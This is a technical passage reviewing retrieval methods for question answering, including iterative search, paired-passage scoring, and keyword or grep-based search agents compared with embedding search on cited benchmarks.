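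A system that searches documents in several steps can use the headings directly. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) gave language models an outline of each document's sections. Accuracy rose by between 6% and 35% with embedding search and by between 2% and 25% with keyword search.

### Splitting the question and searching again

A single question vector has to represent every part of the question. Splitting the question gives each part its own search. This works well when the parts don't depend on each other, such as "What was the revenue in 2022?" and "What was the revenue in 2023?", because the searches can run in parallel.

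The *Parasite* question is harder to split in advance. "Who directed *Parasite*?" makes a good search, but "When was that person born?" has no name in it until the first search finds one. The system has to search, read the director passage, insert "Bong Joon-ho" and search again. If it picks the wrong director, the second search will find good evidence about the wrong person.

How many more tokens repeated search uses than a single search depends on the documents. *AgenticRAG* (2026) compares the two on two benchmarks. On BRIGHT, repeated search used 52,300 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many as a single search, and the share of relevant documents found in first place rose from 8.41% to 49.6%. On FinanceBench, whose questions concern long company filings, it used 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many. It answered 92% of those questions correctly, close to the 94% the generator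 reached when given the right evidence directly. Allowing several queries per step cut average tool calls from 6.79 to 4.79 with similar recall.

Adding steps to a pipeline doesn't always help. Some of the pipelines that Levy and colleagues tested checked each draft answer and revised the evidence if the check failed. Answers were most faithful to their sources when these checks were off, because a revision could discard good passages. In one multi-step example, a revision removed 14 of 15 passages. A system that searches again should therefore add to its existing evidence without discarding any, at least until every requirement has support.

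### Choosing passages together

Repeated search usually needs a language model to write each new query. Ko, Jiang and Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Independent Passages*, get part of the same effect with embeddings alone:

1. Retrieve the five passages closest to the question.
2. Append each of them to the question, which makes five new queries.
3. For each new query, retrieve five more passages.
4. Compare the scores of the five single passages and the 25 pairs, and keep the highest.

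For a first passage $p_1$ and a second passage $p_2$, the pair's score is

$$s(p_1, p_2 \mid q) = \cos\big(E_q(p_1 \oplus q),\, E_p(p_2)\big)$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the encoders for queries and passages, and $\oplus$ joins two texts. With the director passage attached, the *Parasite* question contains the name Bong Joon-ho, so the birth passage should be much easier to find.

Ko and colleagues write that this prevents redundancy, but the formula alone does not, because a near-copy of the director passage is also very close to a query that contains that passage. Any protection must come from training. Ko and colleagues train the retriever to give high scores to passages and pairs that make the correct answer more probable for a fixed generator, and a copy adds little to that probability.

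Without this training, the method's exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA was 4.3 percentage points higher than an ordinary retriever's. After both were trained, the lead shrank to 0.4 to 0.6 points. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, it was 1.1 points. So learning from the generator's answers seems to give much of the benefit even when the retriever scores passages separately. The generator was small, with 780 million parameters. Each test also had only 1,000 questions, so differences of half a point are well within chance.

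The method stops at two passages, which is too few for many questions, while the set-scoring system described earlier handles larger sets. The two-passage method also always returns something, and it never learned to recognize insufficient evidence because the team removed training questions whose answer was missing from the top 100 passages.

### Agents that search with keywords and file tools

An agent is a language model that chooses a search, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Several studies from 2026 replaced the agent's embedding search with BM25 or ordinary file tools such as grep, which finds every line containing a given word or pattern. Most used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents.

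*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares embedding search with file tools, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) introduces a BM25 agent and compares it with older agents, all running on GPT-5.

| Study | Agent's search | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 embeddings, 8 billion | 69.0% | $1,440 |
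| Li and colleagues | grep and other file tools | 80.0% | $1,016 |
| Hsu and colleagues | BM25, older agent | 58.3% | $400 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Qwen3 embeddings, older agent | 73.0% | $361 |
| Hsu and colleagues | BM25, new agent | 74.6% | $95 |

File tools were more accurate and cheaper than embedding search, mainly because they let the agent search within documents, rather than because they found more of the right ones. The agent could look for an exact phrase, read the lines around it and use a new name from those lines in its next search. The embedding agent lacked a good way to locate evidence within the documents it retrieved. Li and colleagues report that file tools often did better even when the embedding agent had already retrieved some or all of the evidence.

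The BM25 results support the same conclusion. In the older agent, embeddings beat BM25 by almost 15 points. Hsu and colleagues then tuned BM25 for long documents, kept up to 1,000 results per search, and let the model page through excerpts before opening any documents. The 74.6% result shows that better tools for reading the results can make up for a weaker ranking. It doesn't show that BM25 ranks better, because the embedding search didn't get the same improvements. There was still room for improvement. With GPT-5.5, which answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, 94.7% of the evidence documents appeared in the search results, but the model saw excerpts from only 73.6%.

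*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support. The study compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and agent software. Grep beat vector search in all ten when the search results went directly into the prompt, but vector search won in five when the results went to a file that the agent had to open. A second experiment seems to repeat the first with the full histories but gives different figures. Claude Opus 4.6 in the team's own software scored 93.1% with grep and 83.6% with vector search in the first experiment, and 89.7% and 92.2% in the second. That software also starts by giving the agent 15 results from a vector search, so even its grep runs apparently had some help from embeddings. The researchers note that the answers are often exact dates, counts or phrases, which suits grep.

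Keyword agents don't always outperform vector-based systems. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) reports that its agent achieved, on average, a little over 88% of an ordinary vector-based system's scores.

### Keeping embeddings as a cheap first stage

Grep finds nothing if the agent never guesses the right word, and it doesn't rank files by how promising they are. Both problems get worse as an archive grows. According to *DR-DCI* (2026), file commands over a whole collection become slow and unstable at larger sizes. Its agent uses a retriever to bring documents into a small workspace and runs file commands only there. The agent remained effective on collections of 100,000 to 10 million documents.

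*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) uses embeddings in an even more limited way. An embedding search ranks the documents, and a fast version of grep then goes through them in that order. The tool shows the agent only the first 30 matches, so the order decides which ones it sees. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with GPT-5.4 mini, the results were:

| Agent's search | Correct answers | Tool calls per question |
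|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 55% | 68.0 |
| File tools only | 78% | 99.1 |
| File tools, in the order set by embeddings | 80% | 29.8 |
| The same, with starting passages and reranked matches | 84% | 23.9 |

With so few questions, the differences between 78%, 80% and 84% could be due to chance. The drop in tool calls is too large to be chance, but the team also changed how much of its earlier results the agent keeps, which may explain part of the drop. When the team enlarged the collection to a million documents, the full version still answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for an agent that preselects documents with BM25.

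Embeddings do this job well. They were good at finding the right group of tables but poor at choosing within it, and here they only have to suggest where the agent should look. If their suggestions are in the wrong order, the agent takes longer to find the evidence, but a generator that receives only the top five results may not get it at all.

Most questions may not need an agent. On FinanceBench, repeated search used about 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search, which used about 14,700. If every question starts with a single search and a sufficiency check sends 30% of them on to repeated search, the average is 14,700 + 0.3 × 114,800, or about 49,000 tokens. That is less than half as many as repeated search uses when applied to every question. The saving depends on the check, since any insufficient set of passages it accepts goes to the generator without a second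 search.

### Testing repairs in the complete system

Repairs overlap, so combining them usually gains less than the sum of their separate gains. For example, a stronger embedding model leaves a reranker fewer errors to correct. Levy and colleagues tested 17 combinations of retrieval improvements and found that the combined gain fell short of the sum by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%.

The best combination also changed with the size of the archive. A fairly simple pipeline ranked passages best with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one overtook it at 25,000 and was 13.7% better at 200,000. A repair that seems unnecessary in a small pilot may therefore be worth adding as the archive grows.

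Better retrieval scores didn't predict better-supported answers. In the configurations where Levy and colleagues measured both, the correlation between nDCG and how closely the answers kept to the retrieved text was −0.01. A language model judged the answers, and other judges agreed with it only moderately. This disagreement would weaken any real correlation. Even so, someone who adds a reranker or a second search should rerun both the retrieval test and the support check, with the other repairs switched on and the full archive in the index.
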